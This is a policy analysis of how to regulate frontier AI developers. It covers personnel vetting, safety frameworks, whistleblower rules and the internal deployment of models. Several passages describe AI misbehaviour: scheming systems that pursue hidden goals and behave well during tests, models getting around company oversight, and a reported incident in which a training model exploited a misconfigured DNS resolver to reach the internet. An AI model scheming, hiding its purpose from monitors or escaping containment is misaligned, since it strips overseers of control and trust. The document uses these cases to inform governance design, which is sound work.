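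The second regime is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls pathogens and toxins such as Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. A laboratory applies to register, specifying the agents it will hold, the rooms it will use and the people who will have access. It must name a responsible official, write a security plan and admit inspectors. The government can refuse an application or revoke a registration later.

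The FBI also checks each person who will have access. It looks for disqualifications set out in federal law, including convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison and suspected links to terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability itself and continue to monitor it.

The choice between these regimes matters a great deal to AI companies because they recruit researchers from around the world. Suppose a developer has 500 people with access to its weights or training code, and 200 of them are not US citizens. Only citizens can get a normal security clearance. In unusual cases, the government can give limited access to a foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills, but not to Top Secret information. Copying this rule could remove up to 200 people from their jobs. Some of them would probably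 join competitors abroad and take with them knowledge of the training methods the rule was meant to protect.

Under the select-agent rules, the developer could keep most of the 200. The law excludes citizens of countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, unless they are permanent residents. It does not exclude citizens of China, one of the states AI companies worry about most. The background check is much shallower than a clearance investigation, and would catch a person with a serious criminal record more easily than a carefully prepared spy.

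Private vetting is a third possibility. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with checks ranging from basic ones for the lowest tier to interviews with employees and their referees for the highest. People in the top tier would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. The researchers call this "the strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but are unsure whether it would be enough against states. Private employers can't search intelligence files. They also can't simply refuse to employ foreigners, because US law generally forbids discrimination by national origin, and often by citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

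A sensible licence condition would combine these approaches. Everyone with access to weights or major research secrets would pass a government check like the FBI's. The few who could copy a complete model on their own would undergo an investigation closer to the one for a security clearance, with a route for foreign nationals. Better still, the developer could require two people to approve any copy of a complete model, so that fewer employees need that degree of trust. Officials could run this system using staff lists and access records, without evaluating a model.

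The select-agent comparison has one important limit. A laboratory doesn't have to test whether Ebola virus is dangerous, because the government has already listed it as a select agent. Frontier developers produce new models every few months, and no comparable list exists for those models.

### How much security a model needs

An auditor can therefore check a developer's defences without evaluating its models, but deciding how strong those defences should be requires model evaluations. Anthropic would require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". The theft of a model no better than one anybody can download harms the developer's business and hardly anyone else, but the theft of a model that can find serious flaws in the software that runs hospitals could be a disaster. The developers of these two models might have identical networks, and an auditor who looked only at the networks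 couldn't tell whether either was secure enough.

The EU Code has the same difficulty. It exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model whose weights are publicly available, and a developer can't justify the exemption without comparing the two. The FRONTIER Act would have an independent verification organisation judge whether a very large developer's risk measures are adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that test to security measures also requires some estimate of what a thief could do with the model.

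Capability evaluations matter most for security obligations. A test showing that a model refuses dangerous requests is little evidence of how dangerous its theft would be, because a thief can retrain the model to comply. Propensity, or how the model tends to behave, matters more when the model itself might be the insider, but a developer can rely less on propensity tests by treating every AI agent as a possible saboteur and restricting what it can access.

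Defenders of entity-based rules can reply that the law should tie security requirements to company size. For example, Congress could require SL3 of every large developer under the FRONTIER Act and SL4 of every very large one. Mitch and colleagues suggest a similar system based on training compute, with the strictest requirements for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and lighter ones for those between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. An official could use a company's accounts or hardware records to assign it to a tier.

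This is a good reply because a rough tier is enough for most of these companies. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on AI is likely to have something worth stealing, including research secrets that no model evaluation would reveal. The tier also applies during training, when a thief could already copy a partly trained model that evaluators may not have examined. And a developer can't weaken its security requirements by making its model do badly in a test.

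Tiers would misclassify some companies, however, just as the coverage thresholds do. An agency could correct some of these mistakes by moving a developer into a higher tier when an evaluation or incident provides good evidence of a dangerous capability. The basic duty would still apply without an evaluation.

Legislators would still need some general knowledge of frontier models to choose the level for each tier. Requiring SL5 of every developer could be very expensive and limit how they train models, though legislators might still favor it because a theft is irreversible. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the network off from the internet and require developers to move large amounts of data between protected sites on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several locations.

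## Governance obligations and the people held responsible

A developer with excellent security can still release a dangerous model if its managers ignore their own test results. Governance duties cover how a company makes such decisions and who answers for them. Officials can check compliance with most of these duties by reading documents and interviewing staff. Ensuring that the duties change the company's behaviour is harder, because a developer that writes its own rules can make them easy to meet.

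### The duties and the evidence for them

The central duty is to have a safety framework and follow it. The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and how the company reviews those thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list.

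The developer must also comply with its framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework that a committee will read the results of biological weapons tests before each release, an investigator can check this by comparing the committee's minutes with the release dates, without repeating the tests.

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Who can face a penalty |
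|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** (state laws, FRONTIER Act) | The published framework and records of what the company did | The company |
| **Named accountable officer** (Anthropic's proposal) | A name in the framework | The company |
| **Chief risk officer with a line to the board** (banking rules) | The appointment, the reporting line and board minutes | The company |
| **Annual certification** (Anthropic's proposal) | A statement filed with the agency | The company, and possibly whoever signs |
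| **No false statements** (state laws, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's proposal) | Internal records that match the company's statements | The company |
| **Whistleblower protection** (California, Illinois, Anthropic's proposal) | A written procedure and a log of reports and replies | The company |
| **Notice of ownership changes** (New York, Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | An updated disclosure statement | The company |

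The company pays the fine in nearly every case, and the fine can be small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. But under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, a 100-day breach could cost $100 million.

### How developers have changed their own frameworks

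The leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and they have revised them several times. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, takes a dim view of this record. In the past two years, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three of the top companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI lists no cases there, but episodes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fit the description:

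- **Anthropic** promised in 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more conditional one. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
- **OpenAI** added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the competitor.
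- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, which describes a model and its testing, only weeks later. It said that the first release was experimental. Critics thought the delay broke Google's earlier promises to be open about safety testing.

Anthropic's explanation is a serious argument against expecting one company to stop while its rivals continue, and it also supports a law that binds all of them. OpenAI's conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

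SB 53 would have allowed the changes by Anthropic and OpenAI, because a large developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would have made more difference to Google, because it requires a transparency report by the time a model is deployed. Google might have argued that an experimental release was mainly for evaluating the model, a purpose SB 53 does not count as deployment, but that would be a weak defence for a product open to the general public.

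In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute exposed another problem, which is that a company that writes its own rules has an advantage in arguments about what they mean.

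### Minimum content set by a regulator

Critics can fairly object that such laws require paperwork but let each company choose its own standard. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a framework with a high danger threshold and modest safeguards could satisfy it.

One reply is that a regulator can set minimum content. Under section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every subject in the framework, not just security, and review those requirements at least once a year. Their effect would depend on how specific they are. A weak rule might require a framework to contain a threshold for biological risk, while a stronger one might require it to name the test, the result that counts as dangerous, the person who decides what happens next and the safeguards required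 before release.

The bill clearly permits the weak rule, but as with security, it is less clear whether the bill permits the strong one. So Congress would do better to let the Under Secretary decide what counts as adequate.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for five kinds of risk, from weapons to large-scale manipulation, and update them on a fixed cycle. Developers could contribute evidence but would not make the final decision. Frameworks would also have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety methods improved, but it could not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle.

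This would prevent the kind of retreat that ARI complains about, including one that the regulator might favour under political pressure. But comparing this year's margin of safety with last year's requires estimating how dangerous the models are and how well their safeguards work. A regulator can check that a framework names a test and a decision-maker without evaluating any model, but it has to rely on evaluations to judge whether the threshold is low enough.

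### False statements and annual certification

The other reply to the paperwork objection is that companies can be liable for lying. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

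The exemption handles honest mistakes well. A developer that ran sensible tests and reported a low risk would not be liable if the tests later proved wrong. But a developer that avoided testing so it could truthfully report no evidence of danger would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

The FRONTIER Act's general ban is narrower, covering only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, and only in the transparency report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model. Separate provisions penalise false registration details and misrepresentations in certain reports by very large developers. If a chief executive falsely told an interviewer that the company had never released a model against its safety team's advice, California's ban could apply but the federal one would not. Congress should adopt California's wording, especially since the federal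 bill would displace much of the state law.

Liability for false statements also encourages developers to be vague. A cautious lawyer would recommend "we use appropriate safeguards", which is almost impossible to disprove, over "we will not release a model until outside testers have spent four weeks on it", which is easy to check. The ban on false statements therefore works best together with minimum content rules that require precise commitments.

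Annual certification makes a false claim easier to identify. Anthropic's proposal would require each developer to certify to a government agency every year that it had complied with its framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The proposal doesn't specify who would sign or whether that person could owe the penalty. The signer would face some personal risk under general federal law, since knowingly and wilfully making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

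American company law goes further, and since 2002 has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. They can go to prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Executives can certify these reports because accounting rules define what accurate accounts look like. An AI executive could just as firmly certify that a committee met or that testers had four weeks, but certifying that a model's remaining risk is acceptable would be closer to giving an opinion.

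### Whistleblowers

Outsiders seldom know when a company has ignored its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. This provision does not protect disclosures to journalists.

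A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

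These protections are strong but cover rather few people. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers that someone has deleted test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Anthropic's proposal would open internal channels to contractors as well as employees, which makes sense because outside testers may be the first to notice a problem.

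Illinois has a similar channel, but the General Assembly's engrossed text lacks California's rule on the burden of proof. The amended New York act, as published by the New York State Senate, has no whistleblower section. Neither does the FRONTIER Act, which would let anyone report an incident confidentially but would not protect an employee from dismissal for reporting one. A separate bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect current and former employees and contractors. Representative Obernolte introduced both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, so combining them should not be politically difficult.

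### Changes of owner

New owners can change a company's attitude to risk without changing its framework. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever a frontier model changes owners or the information on file materially changes. The 5% rule for naming owners covers only private companies. A listed company must name only owners of 50% or more, so it need not name an investor with 40% and considerable influence.

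These provisions only require notice, so an official who learned that a buyer planned to dissolve the safety team could not use them to stop the sale. Banking law is stricter. Anyone who wants to acquire control of an American bank must generally notify a regulator in advance, and the regulator can object. A licence for AI developers could include the same condition. Officials would examine the buyer's record, finances and plans, and would not need to evaluate a model to do so.

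### Officers with the power to object

None of the three state laws requires a developer to name the person responsible for its framework. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would have an auditor assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to implement the framework. Anthropic and ARI would require developers to name an accountable officer.

When a company names a responsible officer, investigators know whom to question, but the officer's authority matters more, because the company could choose someone with no power to delay a release. American rules for the largest bank holding companies require a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the chief executive can't easily suppress a warning. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests a similar role, separate from responsibility for research and product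 development.

An inspector could test this arrangement by asking for the last three warnings the officer sent to the board and what the directors did about them. If the officer sent none in a year with several major releases, the inspector should ask why. The inspector could also ask whether the officer's bonus depends on shipping products on time.

### The UK's "fit and proper" test

Britain lets regulators judge the people in such jobs as well as the companies that employ them. A scandal over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, helped lead to a parliamentary report recommending a change in banking culture. That report in turn led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, as Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, recounts. It began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. For senior managers,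 it works as follows:

1. **Prior approval.** The firm applies for a named person to perform a specified role, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The regulator can refuse unless it is satisfied that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness.
2. **A statement of responsibilities.** The application includes a document setting out what the person will be in charge of. Larger firms also keep a map showing how responsibilities fit together, which makes gaps easier to spot.
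3. **Personal liability.** If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager. It has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.
4. **Removal.** The regulator can withdraw its approval or ban the person from the industry. The firm must also reassess its senior managers' fitness every year.

Firms themselves certify a larger group of less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm.

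Two cases show what personal liability means in practice. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. Abarca had been too quick to rely on a supplier's assurance that it was ready. The same reasoning could apply to an AI executive who accepted a safety team's one-line assurance without asking what tests it had run.

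Evidence that the regime works is encouraging but limited. The main study is *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the study found that the regime made it easier to hold individuals to account. About 95% of the 120 firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms concerned. The firms were also describing their own conduct to their regulator, and a favourable survey can't show how many failures the regime prevented.

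The regime also has drawbacks. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* notes that the PRA found unintended consequences, including less diverse recruitment. Enforcement cases take a long time, and the PRA regards the regime mainly as a supervisory tool, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020). By 2026 the government and regulators wanted to halve the regulatory burden, as HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* explains. Their plans include requiring prior approval for fewer roles and removing the annual certification of less senior staff from primary legislation, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*.

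A version for frontier AI could be much smaller. If ten developers each had six covered roles, officials would have only 60 people to approve. They could check each person's honesty and finances, as they do for bankers. Competence would be harder to judge because AI safety has no standard qualification, and many of the best candidates would come from a handful of competing companies.

After a failure, the regulator would ask whether the manager took reasonable steps. It could often tell from emails and minutes whether the manager read the test results, followed up warnings and gave the safety team enough time. It would still need expert advice on what a competent manager should have understood from those results.

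A government could also use prior approval to punish companies it dislikes, by rejecting their executives on vague grounds. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that any American supervising agency will now be under political control because the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A law that set narrow grounds for refusal, required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal would reduce this danger, though a delayed appointment could still harm a company.

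### A personal licence for safety officers

Thomas would require all frontier developers to join a private self-regulatory organisation, which would write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. Each developer would designate safety officers, and those who sign off required evaluations could need a licence from the organisation. The officers would sit on a committee drawn from all the companies, with direct access to the organisation's board.

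Thomas compares this to the professional bodies of actuaries and lawyers. The licence would make an officer personally accountable and would remain valid at other developers, which could strengthen the officer's position considerably. An employee who refuses to approve an inadequate test risks being replaced by someone more willing, but a licensed replacement would risk their career by approving it, and the officer who refused could move to a competitor.

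The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not set out the qualifications for a licence or the grounds for losing it. Misconduct would be the easiest ground to apply, because a disciplinary panel could establish that an officer had invented results, concealed a failed test or signed before testing was finished, even if nobody knew how dangerous the model was. Punishing an officer for poor technical judgement would require agreement on what a competent evaluation looks like. Until the field agrees, an honest officer could approve a test that meets every current standard but misses the danger.

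Licensing safety officers could also put responsibility on the wrong person. A safety officer may approve an evaluation, but the chief executive usually decides whether to release the model. The rules should therefore require a chief executive who overrules a safety officer to put the decision and the reasons in writing and send a copy to the board and the regulator.

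## Internal use of AI and automated AI research

AI developers use some models internally without ever releasing them, including for the research that produces the next generation of AI. Laws that begin to apply at release don't cover this use, and a safety officer who signs off on evaluations before each release has no say over it. Duties placed on the company can cover it, because regulators can inspect the company whether or not it is releasing a product.

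### What happens before release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model used inside a company can differ from the version on sale. Customers use a model trained to refuse harmful requests, through an interface that limits and records what they do. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The internal version may also be able to read the company's code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite its instructions. Two systems with the same weights can therefore pose very different risks.

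Internal deployment is already a large part of how developers work. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite OpenAI's goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, spends nine months using it to design a successor, and releases the successor in October after extensive tests. A law that requires a report at release would cover only the October model. Outsiders would never read about the January model, even though it had access to the company's code. If it had damaged the successor's training, outsiders would have no chance to notice before the October tests.

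A company-level duty could require the developer to list the January model, restrict access to it and record its work from the day staff began to rely on it. The select-agent rules for dangerous pathogens already work this way, applying even to a laboratory that never sells anything. The timing matters more as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

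### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three weaknesses in how these regimes treat internal deployment:

- **Unclear scope.** It is often uncertain whether a model that only staff use counts as deployed or is exempt as research.
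- **Point-in-time checks.** The law expects an assessment at a fixed moment, but a developer can keep changing an internal model by fine-tuning it, giving it new tools or copying it into several variants.
- **Information asymmetry.** A product leads to user complaints, outside research and press coverage. An internal system produces none of these, so officials depend on what the company or its employees tell them.

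| | Scope | Changes after a check | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Probably covers internal deployment, with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research | New assessment after a material change, as judged by the developer | A high-level framework and serious incidents; detailed reports once a model is on the market |
| **SB 53** | Covers internal use, but does not define "extensively" | Quarterly summaries and a yearly review of the framework | Summaries, incident reports within 15 days and disclosures by protected whistleblowers |
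| **RAISE Act** | Same as SB 53, but only for models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Summaries, incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers |
| **Risk Evaluation Act** | Developers must take part in testing, but "deploy" means release outside the company | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use", which can include use inside the company. Its rules on general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, but one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, treats a provider as having done so once it builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. Internal deployment usually involves connecting a model to tools and company data, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internally deployed models.

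Their conclusion on scope also narrows the third gap they identify, although they don't make the connection. They warn that European officials would not receive a detailed report on a model used only internally, because the Code requires one only when a developer places a model on the market. If internal deployment counts as placing it on the market, the developer would have to submit the report. The European Commission could settle this question in its guidelines.

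The gaps in the federal bill reinforce one another. The bill bans developers from deploying a system if they haven't complied with the testing programme, but using a system only internally doesn't count as deployment. Kwon and Casper say that internal systems therefore face no enforcement mechanism. That may be too strong, since the bill's fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part appears to apply whether or not the developer releases anything. But the Department of Energy can't request the weights of a model it doesn't know exists, and it can demand the information it needs to identify the companies the bill covers only from those companies.

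New York's registration requirement solves only part of this problem, because officials learn from it which developers to ask but not what systems those developers run.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the weakness of periodic checks with an example. A developer assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to more tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the developer's own criteria. The next quarterly report will contain a summary but not the underlying test data, and neither state law provides a way to verify the summary.

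### The dangers that Stix and colleagues describe

In an earlier review, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about existing legal language. They examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of them and that some definitions expressly included internal use.

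American legislators have since moved away from that broad reading. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they cover internal use in separate clauses. This is clearer than stretching the definition of deployment, but a duty triggered by deployment doesn't apply to internal use unless the drafters repeat it in those clauses.

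Stix and colleagues focused on two dangers. The first is loss of control. A developer might unknowingly automate its research, or even its safety work, with a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The system could gain access to more resources without anyone noticing. The second is that rapid, automated progress inside one company could give it economic and political power that democratic institutions could not see or check.

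Their review of other industries, including pesticides and new chemical substances, found recurring rules on risk assessment before use, disclosure of critical information and limits on internal access. They made five recommendations, which they addressed to companies:

- Test internal systems for scheming before staff use them, and prepare controls in case a system schemes anyway.
- Specify who can use each advanced system and under what conditions.
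- Set up a board to oversee decisions on internal deployment and a technical team to monitor the systems.
- Write a report on each system before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies.
- Agree on emergency plans with governments.

A regulator could turn most of these into duties and check them from documents, though a report on a system would be thin without any test results. The test for scheming is different because it measures how a system tends to behave. It is also the measure most likely to fail at its purpose, since a scheming system has a reason to behave well during a test. The access limits and monitoring would still help if the test missed a scheming system.

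### What the internal-use clauses cover

Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. New York's provisions are nearly identical.

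The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, omits the word "extensively", so a large developer's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. The bill also slightly tightens the rules on the reporting schedule. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing, whereas the federal Under Secretary would have to agree to any alternative.

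For very large developers, the bill's independent assessments would cover internal use as well as release. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict internal use in an emergency.

| Source | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 and RAISE Act** | "use it extensively internally" | How many users, how much computing or how much reliance is extensive |
| **FRONTIER Act, framework** | "whether to internally utilize such model" | Whether a model that acts through tools during training is already in use |
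| **FRONTIER Act, quarterly report** | "a summary of an assessment" | How thorough the assessment must be |
| **FRONTIER Act, emergency power** | "development, deployment, or internal use" | Where development ends and use begins, though the power covers both |
| **Anthropic's proposal** | "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally" | How much riskier than its public models, and who decides |

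None of these texts defines internal use. If a developer lets its parent company use an unreleased model, the parent might count as a third party, which would make this deployment, or as part of the same business. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to an outside contractor mainly for help developing it is expressly not deployment, but the bill doesn't specify whether the contractor's work is internal use. A partly trained model is not a frontier model under the bill until its training passes 10^26 operations, even if staff already rely on it.

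The FRONTIER Act's rule on changed models has a similar gap. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", and deployment involves outsiders. Allowing a developer's internal agents to launch training runs would therefore not count as a substantial modification. The bill partly addresses this for very large developers, whose assessor must consider internal use when deciding how often to report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk.

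Congress could close most of these gaps by defining internal use as any operation of a model by or for a developer or its affiliates, except in a closed test environment. The definition should include operation by another AI system, and training in which the model can act on anything outside its sandbox. It should also cover unfinished versions of a model that the developer intends to train past the threshold.

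### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's proposal goes further than general clauses on internal use. It would make automated research and development a separate risk category, alongside biological weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. The category covers research in "key domains that could accelerate or amplify" the other three. Developers would have to test for the ability to automate such research, publish a summary of the results and assess the remaining risk every six months.

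The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent category. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's role in weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or escape from control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could automate nearly all its research without having to discuss it, unless its own assessment linked the automation to one of those harms. Anthropic's approach is better here, because officials need to know that research is accelerating before anyone can say which danger it will hasten.

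Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes it as AI fully automating AI research, which could cause an "intelligence explosion" of very rapid progress. The report lists this among the problems California will still need to address beyond SB 53.

In November 2026, Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Such a ban would have to distinguish full automation from the AI assistance that developers use every day. ControlAI's proposed prohibition on AI that improves or develops other AI systems does not make this distinction clearly, and if read strictly, it would forbid ordinary coding assistants.

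Full automation of AI research might deserve separate treatment from partial automation because even a small share of human work can greatly limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project a hundred times faster than people could, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. If the tasks have to be done in sequence, the project takes 10.9% of its original time, so research is about nine times faster. If AI takes over the last 10% as well, research becomes a hundred times faster. A ban on full automation would keep the limit that human work places on the speed of research.

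However, a developer could easily comply with a ban in name only by having an employee approve every AI decision without reading it. To detect this, an inspector would need records of what the employee saw, how long the review took and how often the employee rejected a decision. Enforcing a ban would therefore require most of the records that a reporting duty requires, so legislators could start with the reporting duty while they debate the ban.

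### A duty on the company, step by step

No current law sets complete rules for internal deployment, but a statute or licence could combine six requirements, several based on options Kwon and Casper discuss.

1. **Keep an inventory.** The developer lists every internal system that does significant work or can reach sensitive data. Each entry gives the version, its users, what it can read or change, whether it can start training runs or reach the internet, and which other systems it can call.
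2. **Approve wider access in advance.** A named officer approves the first use by staff and every later increase in permissions. The officer compares the system with the last version that received full approval, so that twenty small changes can't escape review.
3. **Keep logs.** The company records each AI agent's instructions and actions, including changes to code, in a place that neither the agent nor its users can edit.
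4. **Limit unattended training.** A person approves each training run above a set size and confirms at fixed intervals that it should continue. A central control can stop any run.
5. **Measure automation.** The developer tracks how much of its research AI performs and which decisions people still make.
6. **Report changes.** The developer tells the regulator within a fixed time when an agent gains an important permission or the measures of automation pass a set level.

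An auditor can check a great deal of this without testing a model:

| Requirement | Check without testing a model | Question that needs a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | Compare the list with computing bills and access records | Which systems are capable enough to need special care |
| **Approval** | Match the date of each approval with the date access changed | Whether the officer was right to approve |
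| **Logs** | Perform a harmless but forbidden action and see whether it appears | Whether the model can hide its purpose from the people reading the logs |
| **Unattended training** | Order a halt and time it | How much a model could do before the halt |
| **Automation** | Count experiments, approvals and computing use | Whether AI's contributions are important or trivial |
| **Reports** | Compare them with the logs | Whether a change makes the model more dangerous |

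Measuring automation is the hardest of the six. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but doesn't reveal much, because people may still decide what to build and check the result. Knowing who chooses the experiments would be more useful. Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 experiments in January, of which AI agents proposed and started 1,000 without a human decision. In June it ran 20,000, of which agents started 7,000 in this way, so their share rose from 10% to 35%. A rule requiring a report after every rise of ten percentage points would have alerted the regulator well before June.

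Even this number has limits, because seven thousand small adjustments to a training recipe might matter less than one new method. The developer should therefore also report how much compute its agents use and how fast it is making progress, for instance how much less compute it needs each quarter to reach the same performance. Measuring performance requires testing models, but developers already run ordinary capability tests of this kind for their own purposes.

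annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests adding a compulsory wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each version of a model, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The developer could go on training the model in the meantime, and the auditor could approve an early exception in an emergency.

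An auditor can use the hash and the access records to check that the developer waited. But the rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone would have to measure capability. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a wait for every version that can change training code or start large runs. This would delay some harmless models unless the developer removed those permissions.

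Kwon and Casper suggest that a regulator could also penalize a developer by restricting external deployment until the developer shows that its internal conduct complies with the rules. This could be a strong incentive for a company that depends on sales, but a weaker one for a company that keeps its best systems for itself.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. An approval based on those evaluations would have let the model through. Staff found the failures by monitoring the model's use, which is a good argument for keeping logs after approval.

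A security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, occurred the same month. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

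The August measures included stronger sandboxes and more separation from the internet. OpenAI designed them so that a single compromised program or service could not by itself let a model escape. It was still introducing them when a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI's monitoring detected the incident, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) noted that the improvements after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

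The September incident gives some support to company-level duties, because the fault was in the network and a skilled auditor might have found it without testing the model. But an auditor who only read the August design could easily have approved it. The inspection would have to include attempts to break out, and a human tester might still miss a route that a very capable model would find. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually attack its defences, and it acknowledges that it still can't guarantee containment. An auditor can confirm that a network is isolated on paper and withstands ordinary attacks, but whether it will contain a particular model depends on what that model can do.

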